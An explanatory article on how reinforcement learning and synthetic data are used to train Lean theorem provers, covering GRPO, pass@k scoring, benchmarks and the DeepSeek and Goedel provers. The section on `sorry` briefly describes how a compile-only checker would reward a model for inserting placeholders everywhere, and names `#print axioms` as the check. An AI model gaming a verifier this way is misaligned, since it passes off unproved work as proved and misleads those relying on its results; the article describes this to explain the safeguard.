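# Reinforcement learning and synthetic data for Lean theorem provers: what has worked and where gains level off

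## Lean provers and how they are scored

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. Its users write theorems and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step of each proof. New proofs usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. A Lean prover is a language model, or a system built around one, that writes these proofs.

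Mathematics is unusually convenient for training AI because software can check proofs automatically. A language model that answers a maths question in English may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and someone has to read the working to find out. Lean's kernel can check a formal proof without a human reader. Since 2024 several groups have used these checks to train provers on machine-made problems, and scores have risen fast. It is harder to tell how much further the same methods can go, because a score on a Lean benchmark depends not only on the model but also on the number of attempts, the computation used for each attempt and the version of the benchmark.

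### What a proof looks like

The theorem below states that adding a number to zero leaves the number unchanged. It is adapted from *Interlude*, a chapter of an introductory book on Lean. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Nat.plusR` is the book's own definition of addition.

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : n = Nat.plusR 0 n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ m ih =>
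    unfold Nat.plusR
    rw [←ih]
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, and the proof follows the word `by`. The proof is made of tactics, which are commands that act on a goal (a statement still to be proved). Here `induction` splits the theorem into two goals, the case of zero and the case of m + 1, where `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for m. The tactic `rfl` closes the first goal because both sides compute to the same value. In the second, `unfold` replaces `Nat.plusR` with its definition, and `rw` uses `ih` to rewrite one side to match the other.

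The arrow in the last line tells Lean to rewrite from right to left. If the writer forgets it and types `rw [ih]`, the proof fails with this message:

```
unsolved goals
case succ
m : Nat
ih : m = Nat.plusR 0 m
⊢ Nat.plusR 0 m + 1 = Nat.plusR 0 (Nat.plusR 0 m) + 1
```

The symbol ⊢ marks the remaining goal, and the lines above it list the facts available for proving it. The goal has grown longer, which suggests that the rewrite went in the wrong direction. A bare verdict of "incorrect" would not show this. Some provers learn to use such messages to fix their own mistakes.

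Lean accepts a file with `sorry` in place of a proof, but gives a warning. Mathlib's manual calls `sorry` a temporary placeholder, and it is useful for sketching a long proof before filling in the parts. In training a prover, however, a program that checked only whether the file compiled would reward a model for writing `sorry` everywhere. The command `#print axioms` can detect this. According to Lean's reference manual, it lists an axiom named `sorryAx` whenever a theorem, or anything the theorem relies on, is incomplete.

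Tactics do not need to be trustworthy, because they build a proof object that the kernel checks. A bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, not a false theorem. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended.

### One pass or step by step

A prover can produce the proof above in two ways. In whole-proof generation, the model writes all the tactics at once, often after reasoning at length in ordinary language, and Lean then checks the result. In proof search, the model proposes a single tactic, Lean runs it and returns the remaining goals, and the model continues from there. After `induction n`, for example, a search program would have two open goals and could try several tactics on each, dropping those that fail and continuing from those that look promising.

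Search wastes less computation than whole-proof generation when a proof goes wrong early, but it requires constant communication between the model and Lean and a rule for choosing which branch to extend. Whole-proof generation is simpler to run in bulk, and it lets the model plan the entire argument before writing any code.

### From problems to training data

Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean. Most groups get more Lean problems through autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal mathematics into formal statements. Usually only the statement needs translating, since the prover searches for the proof.

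Translation errors can be subtle. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, contains two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the code also allows 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes the statement. For this reason, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained their translator with two filters, which required Lean to accept the syntax and a language model to judge that the meaning was preserved. Their translator passed on 228 of 300 competition problems, against 161 for an earlier one from the Kimina project, but about a quarter of its translations were still wrong.

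With statements in hand, training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a general language model learns to imitate example proofs. Examples run out quickly, so the prover then makes its own through expert iteration. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the loop:

1. The current prover attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved.
2. Lean checks every attempt.
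3. The proofs that pass join the fine-tuning data.
4. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data produces a better prover, which returns to step 1.

A proof found once in a thousand tries becomes a training example, which makes similar proofs more likely in the next round. This process depends on a supply of problems that the prover can just barely solve, because a problem contributes nothing until an attempt solves it.

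### GRPO and the importance of difficulty

Reinforcement learning uses the failed attempts that expert iteration discards, raising the probability of attempts that earn a reward and lowering the probability of those that do not. The most common method for Lean provers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Ren and colleagues drew 256 problems in each training step and sampled 32 attempted proofs for each problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

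For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ
```

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. With k successes, μ is k/G and σ is √(k(G − k))/G. Suppose that one attempt in 32 succeeds. Then μ is 1/32, or about 0.031, and σ is √31/32, or about 0.174. The correct proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, which is about 5.57, while each of the 31 failures gets −0.031/0.174, or about −0.18.

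The update then multiplies each advantage by ρᵢ, the attempt's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. To keep any single step from going too far, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

```
min( ρᵢ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )
```

usually with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. If ε is 0.2, a correct proof stops pulling on the model once its probability has risen by 20%.

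The large advantage of 5.57 applies to a single attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the whole group's update equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the correct attempts and that of the incorrect ones. So σ measures how strongly the model learns from a problem. The table applies these formulas to groups of 32 attempts.

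| Successes in 32 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the update (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the prover learns nothing from that group. If the prover solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 32 attempts, that is about 72% for a problem with a success rate of 1% or 99%. For a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups would have all-zero advantages at the common group size of eight.

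Larger groups of attempts help with hard problems but require more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts to give 95% of the learning signal an unlimited group would give, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for weighting questions differently by difficulty, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The update strength is then σ² instead of σ. A problem with one success in 32 would produce an update about an eighth as strong as an evenly split one, compared with about a third under ordinary GRPO. The extra weight that dividing by σ gives to rarely solved problems may not be a drawback in theorem proving, since these are often the problems researchers most want the prover to learn.

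Whichever formula they use, groups training provers put a lot of effort into choosing problems. Ren and colleagues kept only challenging problems that their fine-tuned model could solve. Lin and colleagues dropped the division by σ and trained only on problems with a success rate above zero and no higher than 75%. As a prover improves, problems become too easy to be useful for training, so a fixed problem set gradually loses its value. Much of the work on synthetic data for Lean is an attempt to replace these problems.

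### Counting attempts with pass@k

Lean can check any number of candidate proofs, so a prover may try a problem many times and needs only one success. The standard score, pass@k, is the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The crudest way is to make k attempts and record whether any of them worked, which gives a noisy result. Evaluators can do better by making n attempts, with n larger than k, and counting the c successes. The unbiased estimate for that problem is

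```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Take ten attempts with two successes, and let k be 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, about 0.67, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. The benchmark score is the mean of the estimates over all problems.

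Scores at different values of k are not directly comparable, because the same model scores higher when it gets more attempts. If a prover solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, its chance of solving it is about 3% at pass@32 and above 99.9% at pass@8192. The results that Lin and colleagues collected on MiniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems, show how much k affects the scores of real provers.

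| Prover (parameters) | pass@32 | pass@1024 | pass@8192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview (72 billion) | 68.9% | – | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | 82.4% | – | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion) | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

Ranking DeepSeek and the larger Goedel model by their scores of 88.9% and 88.1% would put them in the wrong order. Both scores date from mid-2025, and newer systems have scored higher.

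Comparing provers at the same k is not necessarily fair either, because attempts vary in size. In training, He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, cut off proofs at 512 tokens (word fragments), while Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768. Each token also takes far more computation to generate with a 671-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. When Lin and colleagues let their prover correct itself, it could revise a failed proof up to twice within each attempt, so pass@32 in that mode covers up to 96 proofs submitted to Lean.

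Proof search is even harder to place on the same scale. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, a search system called BFS-Prover reached 70.8% on MiniF2F with a budget of 2048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million candidate steps. A Kimina model of the same size reached the same score by writing 1,024 complete proofs. Which one used less computation depends on how long the proofs were and how much computation Lean required, and the budget figures include neither. Total computation would be a better measure, but few groups report it in a form that outsiders can compare.

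### The benchmarks

MiniF2F contains 488 formal statements from high-school competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad and a collection of informal maths problems, with 244 for validation and 244 for testing. Published scores almost always refer to the test half. Researchers often train on the validation half, as Ren et al. and He et al. did.

PutnamBench draws on the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates and is much harder than MiniF2F. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2's larger model solved 88% of MiniF2F but fewer than 50 PutnamBench problems. Researchers usually report the number of PutnamBench problems solved instead of a percentage, and these counts can mislead because the benchmark's size has changed. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark of 644 problems, Ren and colleagues one of 658, and later versions reach 672. Papers can also report different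 counts for the same model. Ren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 problems, while Lin and colleagues reported 47.

ProofNet tests undergraduate textbook mathematics, such as analysis and abstract algebra. Its proofs depend more on knowing the right definitions and library theorems than on clever tricks. It has 371 problems, 186 of them for testing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37.1% of the test problems with 1,024 attempts per problem.

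All three benchmarks have needed corrections because some of their formal statements were false or did not match the intended problem. Both of the 2025 papers used a version of MiniF2F that the Kimina team had repaired, and Ren and colleagues revised one more test problem. Each problem accounts for 0.4 percentage points on MiniF2F's test half, so correcting a few problems can change a prover's score by as much as the gap between two competing provers.

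### Three ways for gains to level off

A flat line on a chart of prover scores can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Additional attempts eventually add little to a prover's score. The larger Goedel model gained 3.7 points on MiniF2F when it went from 32 attempts per problem to 1,024, but only 0.4 points, or one more problem solved, when it went from 1,024 to 8,192. The general pattern follows from the formula for pass@k. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, a prover needs about 0.7/p attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem. Problems it solves once in ten thousand attempts therefore need roughly ten times as many attempts as those it solves once in a thousand. A problem it has no realistic chance of solving needs a different model or method rather than more attempts.

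Training levels off when further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning stops raising the score. Whether it appears to have leveled off can depend on the score used. Lin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise late in training while pass@32 fell, because the model's attempts were becoming more alike. He and colleagues found that GRPO improved their prover's results at small numbers of attempts but made them worse than the original model's at large numbers. A chart of pass@1 alone would show steady progress in both cases. Training may also level off because too few useful problems remain, even though the model could learn more. In that case, the model's attempts at nearly every training problem are either all right or all wrong, and progress would resume with new problems of the right difficulty but not with more passes over the old ones.

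A benchmark reaches its ceiling when few unsolved problems remain. The larger Goedel model scored 92.2% on MiniF2F's test half, leaving 19 problems unsolved, and the reported uncertainty on its pass@32 score was 0.8 points, or about two problems. Two provers near the top can therefore differ considerably in ability but barely in score. The simplest check is to use a harder benchmark. If a prover's score has leveled off on MiniF2F but is still rising on PutnamBench, MiniF2F has become too easy to measure its progress, and the prover's training may be working as well as ever.

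## First DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover models

In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover trained on millions of machine-generated Lean proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 followed in August, adding reinforcement learning and a new form of proof search. In February 2025 a group based mainly at Princeton released Goedel-Prover, along with the problem set it was trained on.

Newer systems have overtaken all three. Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of MiniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts per problem, and six months later the smaller model of its second version solved 84.6%. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists a later system, Seed-Prover, at 99.6%. On PutnamBench, the first Goedel-Prover solved 7 of 644 problems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system of the same name had solved all 672 problems by August 25, 2026, at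 an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four other systems with perfect scores.

These early models' training methods stayed in use after later provers surpassed their scores. Ren and colleagues trained the first stage of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in largely the same way as its two predecessors, and drew on Goedel-Prover's open data.

### How DeepSeek-Prover made its own data

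Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, built their training data in a loop:

1. They scraped 869,659 problems in ordinary language from online exercises, exams and competitions, mostly in algebra and number theory.
2. A 7-billion-parameter maths model translated the problems into Lean. Its first translations were poor, so they fine-tuned it on Mathlib theorems paired with English descriptions by GPT-4.
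3. They filtered out weak statements.
4. The model tried to prove each remaining statement and, in parallel, its negation.
5. They fine-tuned the model on the proofs that Lean accepted, then repeated the process with the improved model until the gains became marginal.

The model graded every statement from "excellent" to "poor", and the researchers dropped the two lowest grades. They also removed statements with contradictory assumptions, which the model found by trying to derive `False` from the assumptions alone. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem can be proved without solving the intended problem. One rejected statement assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

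At least a fifth of these statements were still wrong, and a prover could use up its whole budget trying to prove a false one, so the model also tried to prove each statement's negation. Both searches stopped as soon as either proof was found. Proofs of negations were added to the training data too, so even a mistranslated problem could supply a useful example.

The finished dataset held about 8 million statements with proofs. To measure the effect of its size, Xin and colleagues trained models on portions of it and gave each model 128 attempts per problem.

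| Training proofs | MiniF2F validation half | MiniF2F test half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| 100,000 | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| 8,066,621 | 42.6% | 40.2% |

On the validation half, each step up in data after 10,000 proofs added exactly eight solved problems. The test half looks flatter, since going from 100,000 proofs to 8 million raised the number of solved problems only from 92 to 98.

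Successive rounds of the loop helped more. The test score rose from 34.0% to 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and then 46.3%. The last gain was only three problems, although the validation score was still rising quickly, from 54.5% to 59.4%. The grading prompt used validation problems as its examples of good statements, which may have skewed the training data towards that half of the benchmark.

The quality of the statements mattered as well as the amount of data. With equal amounts of data, a model trained on proofs of highly graded statements scored 42.6%, against 38.1% for one trained on proofs of low-graded statements. Training on translated problems gave 42.6% and training on Mathlib's proofs gave 31.2%, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the translated set contained 13 times as many tokens.

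Extra attempts added little to the finished model's score. It solved 46.3% of the test problems with 64 attempts per problem and 50.0% with 65,536, so about a thousand times as many attempts solved nine more problems.

### What reinforcement learning and search added in V1.5

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained the base model further on mathematics and code, including Lean, and then fine-tuned it on 9.6 million sequences. They used a larger DeepSeek model to annotate the proofs in this data with reasoning in ordinary language. They also inserted Lean's remaining goals as comments between tactics, which taught the prover to continue a half-finished proof.

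The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with groups of 32 attempts and a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted. It trained on only about 4,500 theorems, chosen because the fine-tuned model proved them in some attempts but not others.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's search method, RMaxTS, combines whole-proof generation with step-by-step search. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean finds the first error. The program discards everything from the error onwards and stores the valid tactics as a path in a tree, where each node represents a set of remaining goals. It then picks a node anywhere in the tree, and the model writes a new ending from there.

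The difficulty is choosing the node. A completed proof ends the search, so until then every attempt has earned zero and the program has nothing to compare. RMaxTS therefore uses a substitute reward, which is 1 if an attempt adds a new node to the tree and 0 if it does not. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the option with the highest value of

```
W/N + √( 2 ln(ΣN) / N )
```

until it chooses to expand the node it has reached. Here N is the number of times the program has taken that option, W is the total reward it earned there, and ΣN adds up the counts for all the options at the node. The first term favours branches that keep leading to new goals, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. New goals become harder to find as the tree grows, so old results are a poor guide. Each further visit to a branch reduces the weight of its earlier results by 1%,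 in both W and N.

The table shows each contribution separately on the test half of MiniF2F. The base model's prompt included three example proofs, and the other models generated comments with their reasoning as part of writing each proof.

| Proofs generated per problem | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and RL | SFT and search | SFT, RL and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.7% | 50.4% | 51.6% | – | – |
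| 3,200 | 39.2% | 53.3% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | – | 55.8% | 58.4% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | – | 57.4% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 62.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, almost 21 points at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points at that budget and 2.8 at the largest. Adding search to the final model made almost no difference at 3,200 attempts but gained 2.5 points (six problems) at 102,400. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the reward for new nodes, the discounting of old results or the comments showing Lean's goals. The model's best score, 63.5%, took 204,800 generations per problem, half of them without written reasoning.

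Xin and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the model's underlying ability, because its advantage persisted when the number of attempts was large. Their ProofNet results support this conclusion less well. Reinforcement learning raised the test score from 15.9% to 18.2% with 128 attempts, but the models with and without it both scored 23.7% with 25,600 attempts.

### Goedel-Prover's larger problem set

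DeepSeek had not released the data behind V1.5. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) built an open alternative in *Goedel-Prover*, using the 860,000 maths problems with answers in the public Numina collection and another 68,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum.

The Goedel-Prover team trained two models to translate informal math problems into Lean, both starting from the same 32-billion-parameter coding model. They trained translator A on Lean Workbook, an existing set of 140,000 formal statements, and translator B on 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Lean had accepted. Each translator produced eight versions of every problem. The team kept a version if it compiled and if a separate language model judged it faithful to the original problem in at least two of four checks. For each problem, they then randomly picked one of the remaining versions from each translator.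 This gave two statements for 760,000 problems and one for another 123,000, for a total of 1.64 million statements, which they named Goedel-Pset-v1.

The paper uses two translators because the same problem can be easier or harder to prove depending on how the formal statement expresses it. One of its examples asks for a proof that x lies between 0 and 1 if its base-10 logarithm is negative. The prover failed all 16 attempts at translator A's version, which used Mathlib's logarithm, and succeeded in 5 of 16 at translator B's, which wrote x as a power of 10. But translator A's version is false, because Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as that of its absolute value, which makes x = −½ a counterexample. A second translator can therefore help by giving a problem another chance at a correct translation.

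A prover trained on both translators' statements scored 57.6% on MiniF2F, slightly more than with only A's statements (56.5%) or only B's (56.2%). Some of this gain may come from having more training data, because the second translator adds statements for most problems.

Lin and colleagues generated proofs by expert iteration. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 made the first 16 attempts at each statement, and each new Goedel prover made the attempts for the next round. They kept one correct proof per solved statement and restarted fine-tuning from DeepSeek's base model every round. Making the data took most of the compute. For the full set, generating the attempts took 64 GPUs six hours and checking them took 8,000 CPUs ten hours, while one pass of training took four GPUs about 12 hours.

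### More statements or more rounds

Lin and colleagues enlarged the problem set in stages, so readers can compare the effect of adding new statements with the effect of running more rounds.

| Round | Translated statements available | Translated statements solved | Lean Workbook statements solved (of 140,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
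| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

The number of solved problems jumped in rounds 4 and 7, when new statements were added. When the set stayed the same, it grew by only 1% to 3% per round. Progress was similarly slow on Lean Workbook, which never grew.

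Benchmark scores rose more slowly than the number of solved statements. The prover scored 54.1% on MiniF2F in round 6 and 57.6% in round 8, after roughly twice as many solved statements. In a separate test with proofs from the finished prover, the average score on three problem sets kept rising as the number of training statements grew. But adding Mathlib's own theorems in round 6 raised the ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% and lowered the MiniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%.

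Reinforcement learning on top of the finished prover helped less as the number of attempts grew. GRPO raised the MiniF2F score from 57.5% to 60.5% at 32 attempts, but only from 62.7% to 63.1%, or one more problem, at 3,200. During training, the average reward kept rising, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts stopped improving after about 20 steps. The model's use of `try`, which runs a tactic and continues even if it fails, also rose from 1.5 to 5.2 times per proof. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model's proofs had become less varied. In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which started from the same base model, the benefit of reinforcement learning on MiniF2F had grown with the number of attempts.

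### Why most of the compute taught the provers nothing

Expert iteration gains nothing from a problem until an attempt succeeds, and most attempts at hard problems fail. Before Goedel-Prover's last listed round, about 835,000 statements remained unsolved. At sixteen attempts per statement, the round made more than 13 million attempts and proved about 13,000 of them. Some of the remaining statements were unprovable because they had been mistranslated.

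Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem when they trained InternLM2.5-StepProver, a search-based prover, on Lean Workbook. Of the 21,364 CPU days they used, 98.5% went to problems that remained unproved. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because GRPO also needs at least one successful proof in a group of attempts to learn from a problem.

Adding statements continues to yield more proofs, but not necessarily harder ones. When Lin and colleagues added about 758,000 statements in round 7, the number solved rose by 444,500. The existing prover had found these proofs within 16 attempts, so most of the new training data came from problems it could already solve.

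Dong and Ma (2025) responded to the shortage of correct proofs in *STP* by training a model to write new problems as well as solve them. Lin and colleagues tried breaking hard problems into subgoals. OpenAI's o1-preview outlined a proof, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 made 32 attempts at each subgoal. This solved 76 of MiniF2F's 244 validation problems, only one of which was not among the 158 that DeepSeek's prover could solve alone. If a single subgoal went unproved, the whole proof failed. Ren and colleagues later had much more success with a similar division of labour, and they also used the subgoals themselves as training problems.

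## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover

Two provers released in April 2025 reason at length in ordinary language before they write Lean. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Numina, whose problem collection Goedel-Prover had used, made Kimina-Prover Preview with the team behind the Kimi language models.

Finished Lean proofs seldom record how they were found, so both groups lacked examples from which a model could learn to plan a proof. DeepSeek had a general-purpose model plan each proof first and then filled in the Lean. The Kimina team started from finished proofs and had a model write reasoning that could have led to them.

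### From a sketch to a training example

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose language model, could plan a proof but struggled to write complete Lean code. A small prover with 7 billion parameters could write short Lean proofs cheaply but often failed on long ones. Ren and colleagues combined the two:

1. DeepSeek-V3 analyses a theorem in ordinary language and breaks the proof into smaller claims. It writes each claim in Lean with the keyword `have`, which introduces an intermediate result, and puts `sorry` where the proof should go.
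2. A program turns each claim into a theorem of its own.
3. The 7B prover searches for a proof of each one.
4. If it proves them all, the program inserts the proofs into the sketch, which completes the proof of the original theorem.
5. The researchers attach the complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, and the pair becomes a training example.

A small example is the theorem that if a real number x satisfies x³ + x = 10, then x² = 4. A sketch could look like this.

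```
theorem small (x : ℝ) (h : x^3 + x = 10) : x^2 = 4 := by
  have h1 : (x - 2) * (x^2 + 2*x + 5) = 0 := by sorry
  have h2 : x = 2 := by sorry
  have h3 : x^2 = 4 := by sorry
  exact h3
```

The first claim comes from moving the 10 to the left side and factoring. The second factor equals (x + 1)² + 4, which is never zero, so x must be 2, and squaring gives 4. To prove the middle claim, the 7B prover would receive the first two lines below and have to write the rest.

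```
theorem step_two (x : ℝ) (h : x^3 + x = 10)
    (h1 : (x - 2) * (x^2 + 2*x + 5) = 0) : x = 2 := by
  have hpos : 0 < x^2 + 2*x + 5 := by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x + 1)]
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h1 with hz | hz <;> linarith
```

The original goal, x² = 4, is gone, and `h1` is now a premise. The prover can therefore work on this claim even if it has not yet proved the previous one. The other two claims need one tactic each, `linear_combination h` for the first and `norm_num [h2]` for the last. Lean accepts the whole theorem once all three proofs replace the `sorry`s.

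A theorem this easy would not have been among the training examples. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that the 7B prover had failed to solve in one piece but whose subgoals it had all solved. That left hundreds of examples, whereas the first DeepSeek-Prover had trained on 8 million proofs. But each example paired a plan with a proof that the small prover could not have found without the plan.

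### Subgoals as training problems

Each subgoal in the sketches also became two new training problems, one with the earlier claims as premises and one without them. In the version of `step_two` without `h1`, the prover would have to find the factorisation itself. Both versions went into the problem set for expert iteration, so one hard theorem supplied several easier problems of varying difficulty. A theorem that the prover couldn't prove in full could still contribute a proof of one of its parts.

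Ren and colleagues used this method on the validation half of MiniF2F. DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover together solved 220 of its 244 problems during training, and the finished 671-billion-parameter model solved two more with up to 8,192 attempts at each remaining problem. Lin and colleagues had solved only 76 with subgoals, but they made a single pass, whereas the 220 includes every problem solved in any round by a prover that kept improving. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was also trained on the validation problems, but this doesn't fully explain its high score on them, because the finished model also solved 217 of the 244 test problems, which the researchers kept out of training.

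### Training the large model

The large prover started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Its supervised fine-tuning data combined the sketch-based examples with plain Lean proofs from expert iteration, so the model can either write Lean directly or work out a plan first, depending on the prompt.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only proofs that Lean accepted. They noticed that the proofs often departed from the model's own plan, so early in training they added a consistency reward that penalised a proof for leaving out any of the planned `have` claims. In the example above, a proof that reached x = 2 without stating the factorisation would lose some reward even though it was correct. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems with many steps, but give no figures. They also do not give the large model's scores from before reinforcement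 learning, so it is hard to say how much of the final result came from GRPO and how much from the sketches or the size of the model.

The researchers built the small model, released alongside the large one, from the 7B base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and fine-tuned it on proof attempts the large model had made during reinforcement learning. They then put it through the same reinforcement learning stage.

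One of the published proofs shows that the plan and the code can correspond only loosely. The problem, from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), concerns whole numbers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. In its reasoning, the model shows that the quotient is at most 3 and works through the cases. In one of them it derives a wrong equation, reaches a contradiction, starts again and finds the solution (2, 4, 8). The sketch that follows has four claims. The first three are p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, and the fourth, which contains almost all the difficulty, is the entire conclusion of the theorem.

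The reasoning also contains the false claim that pq + pr + qr is at least 4p + 4q + 4r, which the model never corrects. For p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4, the left side is 26 and the right side is 36. The Lean proof does not use this inequality. Since Lean checks only the code, a binary reward can favour reasoning that leads to correct proofs even if the reasoning itself contains errors.

### What written reasoning costs and gains

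Ren and colleagues tested both sizes in both modes on MiniF2F's test half.

| Attempts per problem | 7B, no reasoning | 671B, no reasoning | 7B, with reasoning | 671B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 76.7% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| Average tokens per attempt | 443 | 762 | 4,489 | 6,752 |

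With a single attempt, reasoning adds only two or three points and uses about ten times as many tokens. On a very small token budget, ten attempts without reasoning would probably work better than one with it. Without reasoning, the 7B model scores 55.5% with one attempt and 68.0% with 32, so ten attempts should beat the 58.6% it scores with one reasoned attempt.

At larger budgets, reasoning takes far fewer tokens to reach similar accuracy. The 7B model scored 75.6% in 32 attempts with reasoning, using about 144,000 tokens per problem, but needed 8,192 attempts and about 3.6 million tokens per problem to reach 75.0% without it. The large model scored four points higher with 32 reasoned attempts than with 8,192 attempts without reasoning, and used about a twenty-ninth of the tokens. Without reasoning, the models seem almost never to solve many of the remaining problems, however many attempts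 they make.

The quick mode still included some reasoning. The large model often inserted short comments in ordinary language into its Lean code without being instructed to. These comments may partly explain why its quick proofs were longer than the small model's.

Ren and colleagues also compared the prover with DeepSeek-V3 on 15 recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The prover was given the answer in each formal statement and made 512 attempts to prove it, succeeding on six problems. DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers, working in ordinary language, and got eight right by majority vote among 16 responses. Ren and colleagues took these results as a sign that formal and informal ability were converging, although the two models were doing different tasks.

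### Does a larger model gain more from extra attempts?

With reasoning, the gap on MiniF2F between Ren and colleagues' large and small models widens almost entirely within the first 32 attempts, though they write that it "widens considerably" as the number of attempts rises from 1 to 8,192. The gap is 3.3 points at one attempt, 6.8 at 32, 6.7 at 1,024 and 6.9 at 8,192. Without reasoning, it grows from 4.0 points to 5.8 and then shrinks to 3.3.

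The benchmark's ceiling could be hiding a difference, since the large model had only 27 problems left to solve at 8,192 attempts, 20 of them from the IMO and the American Mathematics Competitions. PutnamBench is hard enough to avoid this problem, and there the large model's lead grew with more attempts. With reasoning, it solved 22 problems in 32 attempts, 33 in 128 and 49 in 1,024, while the small model solved 9, 10 and 11. On ProofNet, however, the gap stayed between 7.5 and 8.2 percentage points over the same range. More attempts therefore don't always widen the larger model's lead, but they seem to when the smaller model still can't solve most of the problems.

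The small model did better on PutnamBench without reasoning, with 23 problems solved, although some of those proofs are disputed.

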